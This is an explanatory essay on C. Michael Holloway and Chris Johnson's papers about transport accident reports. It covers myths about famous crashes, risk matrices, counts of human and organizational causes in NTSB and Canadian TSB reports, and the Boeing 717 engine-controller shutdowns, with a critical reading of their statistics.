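# C. Michael Holloway and Chris Johnson on what accident reports teach safety engineers

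## Why Holloway and Johnson say safety engineers should read accident reports

From 2003 until at least 2011, C. Michael Holloway, a research engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, and Chris Johnson, a computer scientist who spent much of his career at the University of Glasgow, wrote joint papers about official accident reports. They wrote for safety engineers, whose job is to find and remove ways that an aircraft, a railway or a spacecraft could kill someone. Some of the papers draw on professional experience, while others count the causes that investigators cite, study a single software incident closely, or derive principles from a handful of crashes.

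Both men came to the subject through computing. In *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1*, Holloway (2022) described his work at Langley as exploring "epistemic issues in safety-critical systems", or roughly how anyone can know such a system is safe. He was still affiliated with Langley when he and Daw wrote *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025), a conference paper on how to approve new kinds of system. Johnson headed computing science at Glasgow from 2014 to 2020 and then moved to Queen's University Belfast. He has been Chief Scientific Adviser at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology since July 2024, according to his government profile, *Professor Chris Johnson*.

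Holloway and Johnson published their first joint papers in 2003, a survey of logical notations for analysing mishaps and a study of the interrupted mission of SOHO, a European and American solar observatory. That year Johnson also published *Failure in Safety-Critical Systems*, a sixteen-chapter handbook on accident and incident reporting, in which Johnson (2003) thanks Holloway for encouraging him to study NASA's own mishap reporting. In September Holloway chaired a workshop on the subject in Williamsburg, Virginia, where Johnson gave the keynote. The two published counts of causes in accident reports in 2004 and 2005, the paper on reading reports in 2006, a study of maritime accidents in 2007, and *How Past Loss of Control Accidents May Inform Safety Cases* in 2008. They also examined single software incidents and, in *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days*, an American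 method of accident analysis first published in 1928.

### What an accident report contains

An accident report is the full published account of an official investigation, including its findings, causes and recommendations. In *Improving Accident Reports*, Chris Johnson lists systems engineers, human factors specialists, software engineers and meteorologists among the experts who contribute findings. Stuart Johnson, a principal inspector at Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explained in *Report writing for RAIB* (2017) that investigators there write the text themselves, and colleagues and managers review it. Most reports narrate the events in the opening chapters and give the conclusions at the end. In *Using CAE Diagrams to Visualise the Arguments in Accident Reports*, Chris Johnson sees a benefit in this order because readers can form their own view before they read the investigators'.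 However, readers must also remember evidence from many pages earlier.

Holloway and Johnson draw most often on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The Board can make recommendations but cannot regulate, so it has to persuade through its reports. In a statement that Johnson quoted in the Williamsburg keynote, the Board said its primary audience was the people and organizations that can act on its recommendations. It added that it did not want only technicians and specialists to read its reports. The passage is in *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents*, the proceedings compiled by Hayhurst and Holloway (2003). The Board's formal statement of what brought an accident about is called the probable cause. Investigators separately list contributing factors, which they believe helped to bring about the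 accident or made it worse.

Engineers also cite accident reports in the safety cases that their companies present to regulators. A safety case is an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety cases grew out of serious accidents, beginning with the one at the Windscale nuclear site in the late 1950s, according to *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019). Lord Cullen's 1990 report on the Piper Alpha oil platform fire recommended in detail how to prepare safety cases for offshore installations.

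### Myths about accidents

Safety engineers therefore have good reason to know accident reports. But Holloway and Johnson report in *Why System Safety Professionals Should Read Accident Reports* (2006) that, in their experience, few people other than investigators and lawyers regularly read them in full. The paper lists four benefits of doing so, which Holloway (2006) presented in a half-hour talk of the same title at a London conference that June.

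The first benefit is protection against myths about famous accidents, which engineers often know secondhand from conference talks, mailing lists and popular articles. On December 20, 1995, American Airlines flight 965 flew into mountains while trying to land at Cali, Colombia, killing all but 4 of the 163 people aboard. Holloway and Johnson had come across the crash as an example of both software error and investigators' readiness to blame the pilot. They consider both versions oversimplified. The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter on arrival at Mars in September 1999 is usually explained as a mistake about units in the software. That explanation matches the root cause named by the official investigation, but it omits the factors that let the error occur. Holloway and Johnson suggest that an engineer who hears only this explanation will attribute the loss to incompetence and look no further.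 They do not say what the missing factors were in either case. They refer the reader to the reports, which is consistent with their advice but makes the examples weak evidence.

Holloway and Johnson give the example of United Airlines flight 232, which crashed in an emergency landing at Sioux City, Iowa, on July 19, 1989. Of the 296 people aboard, 185 survived. People often cite the accident in support of stricter rules on restraining small children in aircraft, and many have come to think that unrestrained children survived at a lower rate than everyone else. Holloway and Johnson took from the NTSB report that three of the four unrestrained children survived, a rate of 75%, against 62% for "the remaining 284 people". The 284 is probably a slip, because 296 less 4 is 292, and the survival rate would be 62% for 292 people but 64% for 284.

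Four children are also too few to support any inference. If each had the same 62% chance of surviving as the other people aboard, three or more of the four would survive about half the time. One more death would have lowered the children's survival rate to 50%. The figures are enough to correct a false belief about a single crash, but not to judge whether restraints work. Holloway and Johnson note that the NTSB itself called for a change in the rules, and they do not argue against it.

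Other myths concern accidents in general, and one is that causes are easy to find. On October 13, 2001, a school bus with 31 people aboard ran off the side of the road in Omaha, Nebraska, went over a bridge and fell 49 feet into a shallow creek. Four people died. The NTSB's explanation of this seemingly simple accident involved a lane shift through a work zone, narrow lanes, the speed limit, a second bus coming the other way, the lack of any median separation, and unrepaired damage to the bridge railing. The Board's members could not agree unanimously on the probable cause. Omaha is the most useful of the paper's examples because the disagreement shows that a probable cause is a judgement, which well-informed people can dispute from the same evidence.

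Holloway and Johnson also describe a myth of personal invulnerability. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for explaining people's actions by their character rather than their situation. An engineer who makes this error thinks accidents happen to incompetent people, does not feel incompetent, and so expects no accidents. The last myth on their list is that investigators blame individual operators and neglect organizations. Holloway and Johnson had tested this belief by counting causes in US and Canadian reports.

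This argument treats the accident report as the truth against which to check the myth, but Johnson had been less trusting when writing alone. In *Improving Accident Reports*, he complains that such reports often contain fallacious arguments and may ignore contradictory evidence and rival explanations. He takes examples from the Australian report on a fire aboard the dredger Leonardo da Vinci in June 1998, in which a technician suffered burns. The investigators listed poorly marked exits among the causes of the injury, but Johnson could not find how they had established that the exits were poorly marked, and the ship's chief engineer objected to parts of their account. They also gave little attention to a brief blackout on board, which might have made it harder for the technician to find his way out through the smoke. A full report is therefore a better source than a conference anecdote, but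 readers still have to judge whether the investigators' reasoning is sound.

### Rare disasters and the risk matrix

The second benefit concerns unlikely events. Engineers commonly rank hazards on a risk matrix, a grid that plots the severity of a consequence against its likelihood. Holloway and Johnson give a typical example with four grades of severity (catastrophic, critical, marginal, negligible) and five of likelihood (frequent, probable, occasional, remote, improbable). Each of the twenty boxes has one of four shades, which determines what engineers must do about a hazard in that box: eliminate it, eliminate it if practicable and otherwise control it, control it if that is cost-effective, or leave it alone.

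When a hazard is rated catastrophic and remote, the usual rules let engineers either remove it or make it less likely, so that it drops one row in the risk matrix to "improbable". Holloway and Johnson believe that a regular reader of accident reports will remove it if at all possible, because the other response depends on an estimate that people tend to get wrong. If a team puts the chance of a disaster at *p* when the true chance is 100*p*, and adds safeguards that cut the chance tenfold, it will believe that *p*/10 remains. The true chance will be 10*p*, ten times what the team estimated before adding the safeguards. If the engineers had instead changed the design so that the failure could hurt nobody, the error would not have mattered. A US Food and Drug Administration document that Holloway and Johnson quote recommends averaging several people's ratings to make a matrix less subjective,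 but averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the raters share.

As evidence that people underestimate how likely accidents are, Holloway and Johnson list cases in which, as they read them, those responsible understood the consequence but misjudged the odds. NASA knew what a complete failure of the O-ring seals would do to the space shuttle Challenger. It also knew what a hole in the leading edge of a wing would do to Columbia, but greatly underestimated the chance that foam from the fuel tank would make one. The list also includes American Airlines flight 587 and the rudder reversals on United 585 and USAir 427. The 2001 collision of the submarine USS Greeneville with the Japanese vessel Ehime Maru fits less well, because the crew's failure to realise that a ship was overhead was a mistake about one place on one day, and is little evidence of how designers estimate risk.

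A more general problem with the list is that investigators report only on the rare events that happened. If designers assess 10,000 separate hazards and correctly give each a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident over the life of a fleet, about ten will still cause one. Ten reports will then describe events the designers had thought very unlikely, and anyone who reads all ten will conclude that designers are overconfident. Accident reports alone therefore cannot show how often such estimates are too low, because that requires knowing about the other 9,990 hazards. A report can still show that a particular estimate had no good basis when somebody made it. Repeated accidents can also cast doubt on an estimate. The loss of two Boeing 737s to rudder reversals, in 1991 and 1994, is harder to reconcile with a tiny probability than the loss of one would be.

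Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, makes a supporting argument that avoids this problem. *Murphy Was an Optimist* begins with Holloway's remark that accidents almost always result from "incorrect estimates of the likelihood of one or more things", then compares designers' experience with the reliability their systems need. A safety-critical system must usually have less than a one in ten million, or even one in a billion, chance of failing in any given hour. A typical designer halfway through a forty-year career has had less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. By the standard statistical rule, a designer who has seen no failures in 5,000 hours can exclude only failure rates above about one in 1,700 hours. That is about 6,000 times the rate allowed by even the laxer requirement.

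Driscoll's cases are examples of what lies outside that experience. In May 2008, a crack through a diode made it behave as a capacitor, and a space shuttle's four control computers disagreed with one another although none of them was faulty.

Designers therefore can't rely on intuition to judge very small probabilities. This doesn't establish that they underestimate more often than they overestimate, although Driscoll says that they will call a failure "not credible" when it is far more likely than the requirements allow. The advice to deal with severe consequences first applies either way, because it depends only on the estimates being unreliable. Following it can have drawbacks, since removing a hazard altogether may cost money, add weight or reduce a design's function. Holloway and Johnson still want engineers to think about probabilities, and suggest only that "perhaps the balance might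 be off".

### Mathematical models and research directions

The third benefit Holloway and Johnson expect from reading accident reports regularly is a better sense of where mathematical models fail. They also think that engineers in the United States make too little use of mathematical proof in checking software and hardware. Their main example of the limits of models is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999 and lost eleven months later, about ten minutes before its expected landing. The mishap board found that the project had analyzed the propulsion system instead of testing it. The analysis combined models of the parts, and some of the tests behind those models had not been realistic enough. An error in one of these models could pass into the combined analysis, with no test of the whole system to catch it. The board wrote that validation was "potentially compromised in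 some areas", which criticizes how the project checked its work but does not conclude that a bad model destroyed the lander. Holloway and Johnson also complain that formal definitions of cause tend to exclude organizational factors.

The fourth benefit is that researchers may find in accident reports the problems that most need solving. Most recommendations are for a new procedure, training or rule, but some are for research. NTSB examples that were recent in 2006 included research on crew fatigue, the grip of commercial tires on wet pavement, and whether colour vision tests identify the pilots they should. Patterns across many reports had earlier prompted much of the research on terrain warning, collision avoidance and anti-lock brakes.

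Holloway and Johnson attach more warnings to this benefit than to the others. One is about fighting the last war, that is, doing research on problems that no longer matter much. Their story here is about Neil Armstrong, who for a short time after the moon landing was NASA's deputy associate administrator for aeronautics. In 1970 a proposal reached him for automated flight controls that used analog computers, and he rejected it and told the proposers that digital controls were the way to go. (No accident report comes into the story, so it illustrates outdated research more than the misuse of reports.)

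They also warn against two biases. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee or prevent than it was. It can lead researchers to think they have solved a problem they do not yet understand. Technology bias is the assumption that some technology will fix whatever caused the accident, especially a technology in which the researcher has a stake. After the losses of Mars Polar Lander and the Ariane 5 rocket, some researchers explained in papers and talks how their own techniques would have prevented the accident. Holloway and Johnson consider the belief that more automation is always good to be one of the most dangerous and widespread forms of technology bias. They also note that research improves safety only when someone puts it into practice.

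### The evidence and the reception

Holloway and Johnson say the four benefits are based on personal experience and observation. They had done no experiments or case studies to confirm the benefits, which they call hypotheses, and they invite readers to try reading accident reports and see whether it helps. A proper test would have to compare engineers who read accident reports with similar engineers who do not, and allow for the likelihood that people who choose to read them are already more careful.

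Holloway and Johnson cite only one survey, a 1999 questionnaire to safety professionals in the United Kingdom and the United States, which Snowdon and Johnson (1999) reported in *Results of a preliminary survey*. They say it confirmed that remarkably few engineers ever read a complete report, but they quote no figures from it. The survey covers how common it is to read complete reports, not whether reading them does any good.

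It is unclear why engineers do not read the reports. Holloway and Johnson guess that engineers expect to find nothing helpful in them. But Johnson, citing the same survey, had earlier written that many engineers doubt whether the reports are true and trust the stories that designers and managers tell one another more. Encouragement might be enough if engineers think the reports are useless, but if they distrust the reports, investigators would have to show more clearly how the evidence supports the conclusions. Johnson devised diagrams for that purpose. Lack of time may also be an obstacle, since Driscoll says that designers generally do not get the time to read academic papers about failures.

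The 1999 work is also hard to reconcile with the later paper. Snowdon and Johnson complained that accident reports tend to focus on direct causes such as human error and overlook the organizational arrangements behind them. Seven years later, after counting the causes given in accident reports, Johnson and Holloway listed much the same complaint among the myths.

The IET, Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, repeated the four benefits in an undated post with links to official reports on major accidents. The post also presents the conclusions of Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the 2006 loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 and the 14 people aboard. Haddon-Cave was struck by the organizational parallels with the loss of Columbia and thought that everyone involved in aviation safety should have to read the Columbia report. He recommended briefings for Ministry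 of Defence leaders on the lessons of major accidents, which would give them the kind of second-hand account that Holloway and Johnson wanted engineers to go beyond.

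## What investigators blame: counts of causes in US and Canadian reports

Holloway and Johnson tested only one myth on their list with numbers, the belief that investigators blame operators and neglect organizations. This belief combines the claim that investigators blame most accidents on human error with the claim that they stop investigating once they find someone to blame. In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents* (2005), Holloway and Johnson recall hearing both claims at earlier International System Safety Conferences, even from keynote speakers.

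The first claim often comes with a figure of 70 to 80%. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, write that human error has played a part in that share of civil and military aviation accidents. Bredewold (2015), in *Aviation safety*, observes that almost every source settles on 70%, often without defining human error precisely.

### How the 2005 study worked

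Holloway and Johnson collected the 114 full accident reports that the NTSB adopted from 1996 to 2004: 30 on aviation, 28 on rail, 21 on highways, 16 on shipping, 11 on pipelines and 8 on hazardous materials. They left out accident briefs, partly to keep the work manageable and partly to include only complete investigations on which the Board had deliberated.

They copied the NTSB's statement of the probable cause and contributing factors from each report. Working separately, each man then split the statement into single causes and categorized them. They had not fixed the categories beforehand, but both mostly reused nine from an earlier aviation study: human error, maintenance, company, regulation, equipment failure, design, manufacturing, environment and undetermined.

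Report HAR-04-03 shows how causes were counted. In June 2002 a motorcoach ran off Interstate 90 at Victor, New York, and rolled over. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver falling asleep after deliberately failing to rest while off duty. The contributing factors were that a second driver did nothing to stop him, that Arrow Line and its holding company, Coach USA, did not oversee their drivers adequately, and that the passengers had no restraints. One analyst counted five causes here: two human errors, two company failures and one design fault. The analyst counted two company failures only because the NTSB named the parent company as well as the subsidiary.

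The two men sometimes read the same statement differently. HAR-02-03 concerns a truck that hit a school bus near Mountainburg, Arkansas, in May 2001. According to the NTSB, the driver could not stop at the bottom of a ramp because the truck's brakes "had been poorly maintained and inadequately inspected". One analyst found three probable causes: driver error, poor maintenance, and the company's failure to inspect. The other did not think the Board was faulting the driver, and he attributed the poor inspection to the regulator, so he found two causes, maintenance and regulation. They left such disagreements unresolved and reported both sets of results.

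Some months later they merged the nine categories into four. Human error and maintenance became individual causes, and company and regulation became organizational factors. Equipment failure, design and manufacturing went under equipment, and the rest under "other". They expected that some maintenance and manufacturing faults belonged under organizational factors, but preferred to understate the organizational share so that nobody could accuse them of inflating it. They then calculated each group's share of all causes and the share of reports in which it appeared. They also counted the reports with individual causes but no organizational ones, and the reverse.

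### Results for the 114 reports

| | Holloway | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations, share of all causes | 50% | 49% |
| Individuals, share of all causes | 31% | 32% |
| Equipment, share of all causes | 16% | 17% |
| Reports with an organizational cause | 77% | 83% |
| Reports with an individual cause | 59% | 67% |
| Reports with individual but no organizational causes | 16 | 15 |
| Reports with organizational but no individual causes | 40 | 33 |

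The last two rows are most relevant to the claim that investigators stop when they find someone to blame. Holloway and Johnson reason that investigators usually find an operator's mistake sooner than a management failure, so those who stopped early would list only individuals as causes. Just 13 or 14% of the reports did so.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. For highways, Holloway found individual causes in 76% of reports, organizational causes also in 76%, and no report with individual causes alone. If so, no highway report could have organizational causes alone, but he counted four. Across all 114 reports, the percentages imply 37 and 34 reports with organizational but no individual causes, while the paper gives 40 and 33. These errors are too small to affect the conclusion, since on any of these figures, reports with organizational but no individual causes are more than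 twice as common as the reverse.

Aviation is the exception. Both analysts found individual causes and no organizational ones in nine of the 30 aviation reports (30%), compared with six or seven of the 84 reports (about 8%) in the other five modes together. Seven or eight aviation reports had organizational causes and no individual ones. Individuals appeared in 70 or 73% of the aviation reports and organizations in 63%. The critics' complaint therefore has most support in aviation, where people make it most often, though it doesn't describe most aviation reports.

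### Shares of causes and shares of accidents

In the highway results, the prominence of human error depends on whether one counts causes or reports. Each analyst found 29 human errors in the 21 reports, which was 34% of all the causes Holloway identified and 31% of Johnson's. But human error appeared at least once in 67% of the reports by Holloway's count and 71% by Johnson's. If investigators found one driver error and two company failures in every accident, human error would appear in every accident but make up a third of the causes.

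The familiar figure of 70 to 80% for human error is a share of accidents. Wiegmann and Shappell write of accidents attributable "at least in part" to human error, and on that reading the aviation reports in the 2005 study nearly match the figure, with individual causes in 70 or 73% of them. Holloway and Johnson accept that investigators blamed human error in a majority of aviation, rail, marine and highway accidents, if blaming it means only listing an error among the causes. They think the critics mean something stronger, that investigators cite human error much more often than anything else, and they reject that claim.

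However, they do not always keep the two measures apart. At one point they compare the one-third share of highway causes with the often-quoted "75-80%" share of accidents. The share of causes also depends on how the Board wrote its sentences. In a 1998 marine report, the NTSB faulted three bodies in New Orleans for failing to "adequately assess, manage, or mitigate" the risk of ships striking businesses on the waterfront. Johnson and Holloway, in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents* (2007), point out that an analyst could count three factors here, one for each body, or nine, one for each failure by each body. Counting by report avoids this problem because an organization appears in the report either way.

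The distinction matters for the conclusion of the 2005 paper, where Holloway and Johnson suggest scepticism about claims that replacing human operators would greatly reduce accident rates, given how often organizational factors appear. But an accident can have several necessary causes. A machine would not have fallen asleep at the wheel on Interstate 90, however poor the company's oversight. The share of accidents in which an operator's error was necessary would be a better guide to what automation could prevent, and by that measure individuals matter more than their 31 or 32% of causes suggests. Automation may also bring new failures, which these counts don't measure.

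### The Canadian aviation reports

The 2005 study grew out of two earlier counts of aviation reports. One covered 26 NTSB reports from 1996 to 2003. In Johnson and Holloway's later summary of it, 37% of the causes and contributing factors were human error and 48% were organizational. The 2005 figures for aviation are closer together, at 42 or 43% individual and 44 or 47% organizational, probably largely because the study now counted maintenance as an individual cause.

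The other count, in Johnson and Holloway's *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports* (2004), had different results. It covered 27 reports that Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) published between 1996 and 2002, on events ranging from the loss of Swissair flight 111 to incidents in which aircraft came too close to each other. The paper reports that human error made up 56% of probable causes according to one analyst and 75% according to the other. (Its table has 31 of 53 for the first analyst, which is 58%.) Managerial and regulatory failures made up more than a third of the contributing factors but hardly any of the probable causes.

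The gap between 56% and 75% arises partly because the TSB lists causes and contributing factors together without marking which is which, so each analyst had to decide for himself. One found 53 causes and 35 contributing factors, while the other found 44 causes and 71 contributing factors. They nearly agree when causes and factors are combined, with human error making up 44% of the first analyst's total and 45% of the second's. Johnson and Holloway concede that their results reflect their own judgment as well as the TSB's, since they seem to have been predisposed to see human error as a cause and management failure as a contributing factor.

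Holloway and Johnson had hoped to learn whether a "systems" view of accidents, which looks beyond the operator to the conditions of work, was changing what investigators wrote, but they found no sign of it. From 1999 to 2002 neither analyst identified a single managerial or regulatory cause or factor. This may not reflect a real decline, because each analyst found only 34 causes and factors of any kind in those four years. One earlier report, on a loss of control during a go-around in bad weather, supplied 13 of the 27 organizational contributing factors on one analyst's list and 7 of the 13 on the other's. Another report with as many organizational factors after 1998 would have altered the trend.

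The Canadian study supports the modest conclusion that the TSB did not always blame the operator or always ignore organizations, but it doesn't support what Holloway and Johnson later said about it. In 2005 they wrote that their earlier work on both countries had shown organizational and other systemic factors "being cited in the reports more often than" simple human error. The opposite was true for Canada, where Johnson and Holloway had put the aviation figures at 50% for individuals and 22% for organizations. Yet in their 2006 paper on reading accident reports, they again listed the Canadian study among those that "confirmed our intuition". Readers would not learn from the 2005 and 2006 papers that the Canadian reports didn't fit the pattern, although the 2007 maritime paper makes the difference between the two countries clear.

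### Ships in both countries

In their 2007 maritime paper, Johnson and Holloway applied the same approach to 22 NTSB reports and 160 TSB reports. In the American reports, organizations accounted for about 53% of causes and contributing factors and individuals for about 27%. In the Canadian reports, organizations accounted for 12 or 15% and individuals for 50 or 51%. The contrast between the two countries was much the same as in aviation.

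The Canadian organizational figure is probably too low. The paper's method places maintenance and operations in the organizational group, along with company and regulatory failures. Grouped that way, the paper's raw counts give 174 organizational items out of 613 (28%) for one analyst and 133 out of 604 (22%) for the other. Direct human error accounts for 41% and 43%. Human error still outnumbers organizational causes, but by less than the published charts suggest. The maritime paper and the 2005 study also differ on whether maintenance counts as organizational, so comparing their percentages is risky.

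Johnson and Holloway attribute the difference between the countries mainly to the kinds of accident in the samples. Many Canadian reports concern private pilots, small charter vessels and owner-operated boats, often in remote places. A fisherman who runs his own boat has no company management for investigators to blame. The TSB also publishes major and minor cases in one series, whereas the NTSB reports minor ones in briefs, which the American counts leave out. Differences in how the two agencies train investigators and analyse accidents may also contribute.

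### Major accidents and all the others

If the type of accident explains the Canadian results, American figures should be closer to the Canadian ones once smaller accidents are included. Two studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration suggest that they are. Both used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts human causes into four levels: unsafe acts by operators, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organizational influences.

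Wiegmann and Shappell applied it to 119 accidents on scheduled carriers from 1990 to 1996 in which the crew had played some part. Only 16% also involved a supervisory or organizational failure. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2005) covered 1,516 commercial accidents from 1990 to 2002. About two thirds of them, 1,020, involved an error by the crew or a supervisor. Organizational influences appeared in at most 58 of the 1,020, under 6%. In Holloway and Johnson's 2005 study, organizations appeared in 63% of the 30 full aviation reports.

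Both research groups took all their causes from the NTSB, so most of this difference must come from which accidents they included and how they sorted the causes. The larger study covered about 117 commercial accidents a year, while the NTSB adopted three or four full aviation reports a year. Most of the 1,020 accidents involved commuter aircraft, not large airliners. The FAA's classification also has no category for regulators, which accounted for many of the organizational causes that Holloway and Johnson counted.

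Holloway and Johnson foresaw the objection that they had left out the briefs. They replied that this does not affect the results for the reports they studied, and that they claim nothing about any others. The reply is fair, but someone who says that "most accidents are blamed on human error" is usually talking about all accidents. The study cannot refute that claim, though it can refute the narrower charge that the NTSB neglects organizations when it investigates a disaster at length.

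### How reliable the sorting is

Holloway and Johnson also anticipated the objection that they expected this result and may have sorted the causes to fit it. They answered that they had watched for this bias, chosen human error whenever they were in doubt, and listed every report so that anyone could repeat the work. The groupings do lean against their conclusion, which is a better safeguard than good intentions. They also considered whether they had misrepresented their critics, but found it hard to imagine a reading of the two claims that the data would support, although their own discussion of what "blamed" means contains one.

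Holloway and Johnson give no formal measure of how far they agreed. They note that their shares for each category of highway causes never differed by more than eight percentage points, but similar totals can hide disagreements about particular causes. Each man found 29 human errors in the highway reports, but not the same 29, since only one of them thought the Board had faulted the truck driver at Mountainburg. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is how often two people agree on individual items and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Wiegmann and Shappell reported a kappa of 0.71, which is conventionally considered good. Holloway and Johnson could have calculated one for any set of causes they had split in the same way.

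Even if analysts agreed perfectly, it would still be unclear where a category should end. Johnson and Holloway cite a British study of 66 marine accidents, in which a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. One analyst might attribute this to human error, and another to the company's decision about how many people to put aboard. Dekker, a human factors researcher, calls human error "a symptom of trouble deeper inside the system". On that view, it makes little sense to count the officer's mistake and the company's staffing separately and compare the totals.

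### Where investigators stop

All these studies measure what investigators wrote, which may differ from what caused the accidents. Wiegmann and Shappell found few organizational factors and suggested that either such factors matter less in commercial aviation than theory predicts, or they contribute to most accidents but investigators rarely identify them. Counting causes in reports cannot show which explanation is right.

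Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. By 2007 Johnson and Holloway had begun a recount of NTSB aviation reports going back to 1976. Their preliminary results showed a smaller share of operator errors and a larger share of organizational causes in 1996–2004 than in 1976–1984. Human error then appeared to rise again in 2004–2006. These shifts may reflect changes in the airlines, but ideas about accidents also changed over those decades. The organizational share also rose in the Canadian maritime reports between 1996 and 2004, and Johnson and Holloway suggest that new training for investigators may have contributed. The later years of that trend rest on very few cases, since the number of reports fell from 49 in 1996 to 4 in 2004.

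Nancy Leveson is an engineer who devised a method for analysing accidents as failures of control across a whole system. According to Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systemic accident analysis*, she holds that most accident reports rest on simple models of cause and effect and that the analysis often stops too early. Holloway and Johnson's 2005 study tested whether investigators traced causes as far as an organization, but a report can do that and still stop too early in Leveson's sense. In the Interstate 90 case, "failure to provide adequate oversight" counts twice as an organizational cause, but the statement of cause does not explain why two companies failed to oversee their drivers, or what would have made them provide that oversight.

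To test Leveson's criticism, someone would have to analyze finished reports more deeply and see whether the investigators missed anything important. Underwood and Waterson cite studies that claim to have done this, including one that Johnson published with a colleague in 2008.

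## Two aircraft software incidents and the reasoning errors they expose

Leveson also made the influential claim, in 1986, that most accidents involving software come from errors in the requirements specification, the statement of what the software must do. Researchers and investigators have since put growing emphasis on requirements when they explain software failures. In *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software* (2006), Johnson and Holloway argued that people blame requirements too readily. They accepted that bad requirements can cause accidents, but used an incident on a Boeing 717 to show what this diagnosis can hide. A year later they examined an upset on a Boeing 777, which fits their argument less well.

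Both papers use events and causal factors diagrams, which the US Department of Energy developed. The analyst writes each event in a rectangle and joins the rectangles with arrows in the order the events happened. Ovals attached to the rectangles hold conditions that made an event more likely, such as pressure to cut maintenance costs. To separate causes from background, the analyst can ask whether the accident would still have happened without a given event. A diagram shows only what the analyst includes. Johnson and Holloway's first diagram of the Boeing 717 incident runs from take-off to the aircraft's return to service and includes no design decisions, which appear only in a second, more detailed diagram.

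### The Boeing 717 engine shutdowns

On October 4, 2002, a Boeing 717 was climbing out of Launceston, Tasmania, on its way to Sydney when the right engine shut down at about 7,000 feet. The crew had seen no warning, and they landed safely on the other engine. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB)'s *Safety Action* (2003) traces the shutdown to the engine's electronic controller. The controller had two channels, so that one could take over if the other failed. It supplied the electrical signal that held the fuel valve open. When both channels failed, the signal stopped and a spring closed the valve, cutting off the engine's fuel.

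The ATSB believed the two channels had failed for different reasons. Channel A regularly checked its memory by adding up the contents and comparing the result with the expected total, or checksum. The unused part of the memory was full of binary 1s, and one of them had flipped to 0, which changed the total and made the channel fail the check. In channel B, solder joints had cracked at five resistors, probably because the resistors and the circuit board expanded by different amounts as the temperature changed.

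Johnson and Holloway point out that channel A's failure looks like a requirements problem, because the programmers made a wrong assumption about the conditions in which their software would run. The engine manufacturer later changed the software to fill the unused memory with 0s, which are less likely to flip. But the engine would have kept running if channel B had worked. The channels used identical resistor packs, so temperature changes that cracked the joints in one could crack them in the other.

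Suppose each of two channels fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight once in 100 million flights. But if one failure in ten comes from a stress that disables both channels together, both will fail about once in 100,000 flights, a thousand times as often.

Two similar failures followed. On November 24 the left engine of the same aircraft lost power on the way into Hobart, and on November 30 the right engine of an American operator's Boeing 717 shut down. Both controllers had cracked joints in both channels, and the ATSB mentions no memory fault in either. Changing the contents of the unused memory would probably not have prevented either failure. These two cases support Johnson and Holloway's argument better than the Launceston shutdown does, because the shared resistors do not explain why channel A failed there.

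Johnson and Holloway date the later failures to October 24 and 30, which would be 20 and 26 days after the first. By the ATSB's dates, the gaps were 51 and 57 days. The mistake affects one of their criticisms. They thought it odd that the Hobart failure happened after Australia's aviation regulator had ordered daily checks of the aircraft's fault codes, and criticized the ATSB for not discussing this. But the regulator gave that order on November 29, five days after the Hobart failure. Until then only the operator had checked the codes, and it did so for just three days after the Launceston shutdown.

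The manufacturers responded with repairs to the resistors and changes to the software. One software upgrade dealt with intermittent faults that could degrade a channel without alerting maintenance staff. The repairs were voluntary, and the ATSB recommended that the German and US regulators make a package of them compulsory. Johnson and Holloway observe that nobody recommended any change in how the manufacturers work out requirements. They offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. Investigators may be missing a chance to make future products safer, or they may think that perfect requirements are unattainable and that aircraft already in service should come first.

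### How many faults come from requirements

Surveys disagree widely on the share of faults that requirements cause. Johnson and Holloway cite three:

| Survey | What it covered | Share put down to requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Beizer | More than 16,000 bug reports from US government projects | 8% |
| Vinter | More than 1,000 bug reports from seven projects on embedded software | 24% |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | Incidents involving industrial control systems | 40% |

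They doubt that the US government was so much better at requirements than the commercial teams in Vinter's survey. They attribute the difference to classification, since Beizer sorted bugs into several dozen categories and Vinter into nine. An analyst with few categories may count something as a requirements bug when an analyst with more categories would class it differently. Vinter classed 48% of the requirements bugs as misunderstandings, usually disagreements over what a requirement meant. Another analyst might blame those on poor communication or design.

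This explanation is plausible, but Johnson and Holloway did not test it, which would have required sorting one set of bug reports under both schemes. They also blame poor agreement between analysts but give no measure of it. The 40% figure is even harder to compare with the others because it is a share of incidents rather than bugs. Developers fix many bugs before anyone gets hurt, so requirements could account for few bugs and many accidents, or the reverse.

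### The reasoning errors

Johnson and Holloway think several reasoning errors make requirements look more important than the evidence warrants. One is hindsight bias. After an accident, people reason that the requirements must have been deficient, because the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it. By that reasoning, almost any software failure would count as a requirements failure, whatever the investigators found.

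Another reasoning error is the "after this, therefore because of this" fallacy (*post hoc ergo propter hoc*), which treats an earlier event as the cause of a later one because it came first. Requirements work comes early in a project, so analysts who trace an accident back that far may think they have found its underlying cause. Johnson and Holloway cite Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, who pointed instead to poor management and quality control. The example is not a pure case of the fallacy, because requirements do influence everything built from them, but it is still a mistake to assume that the earliest cause is the most important one.

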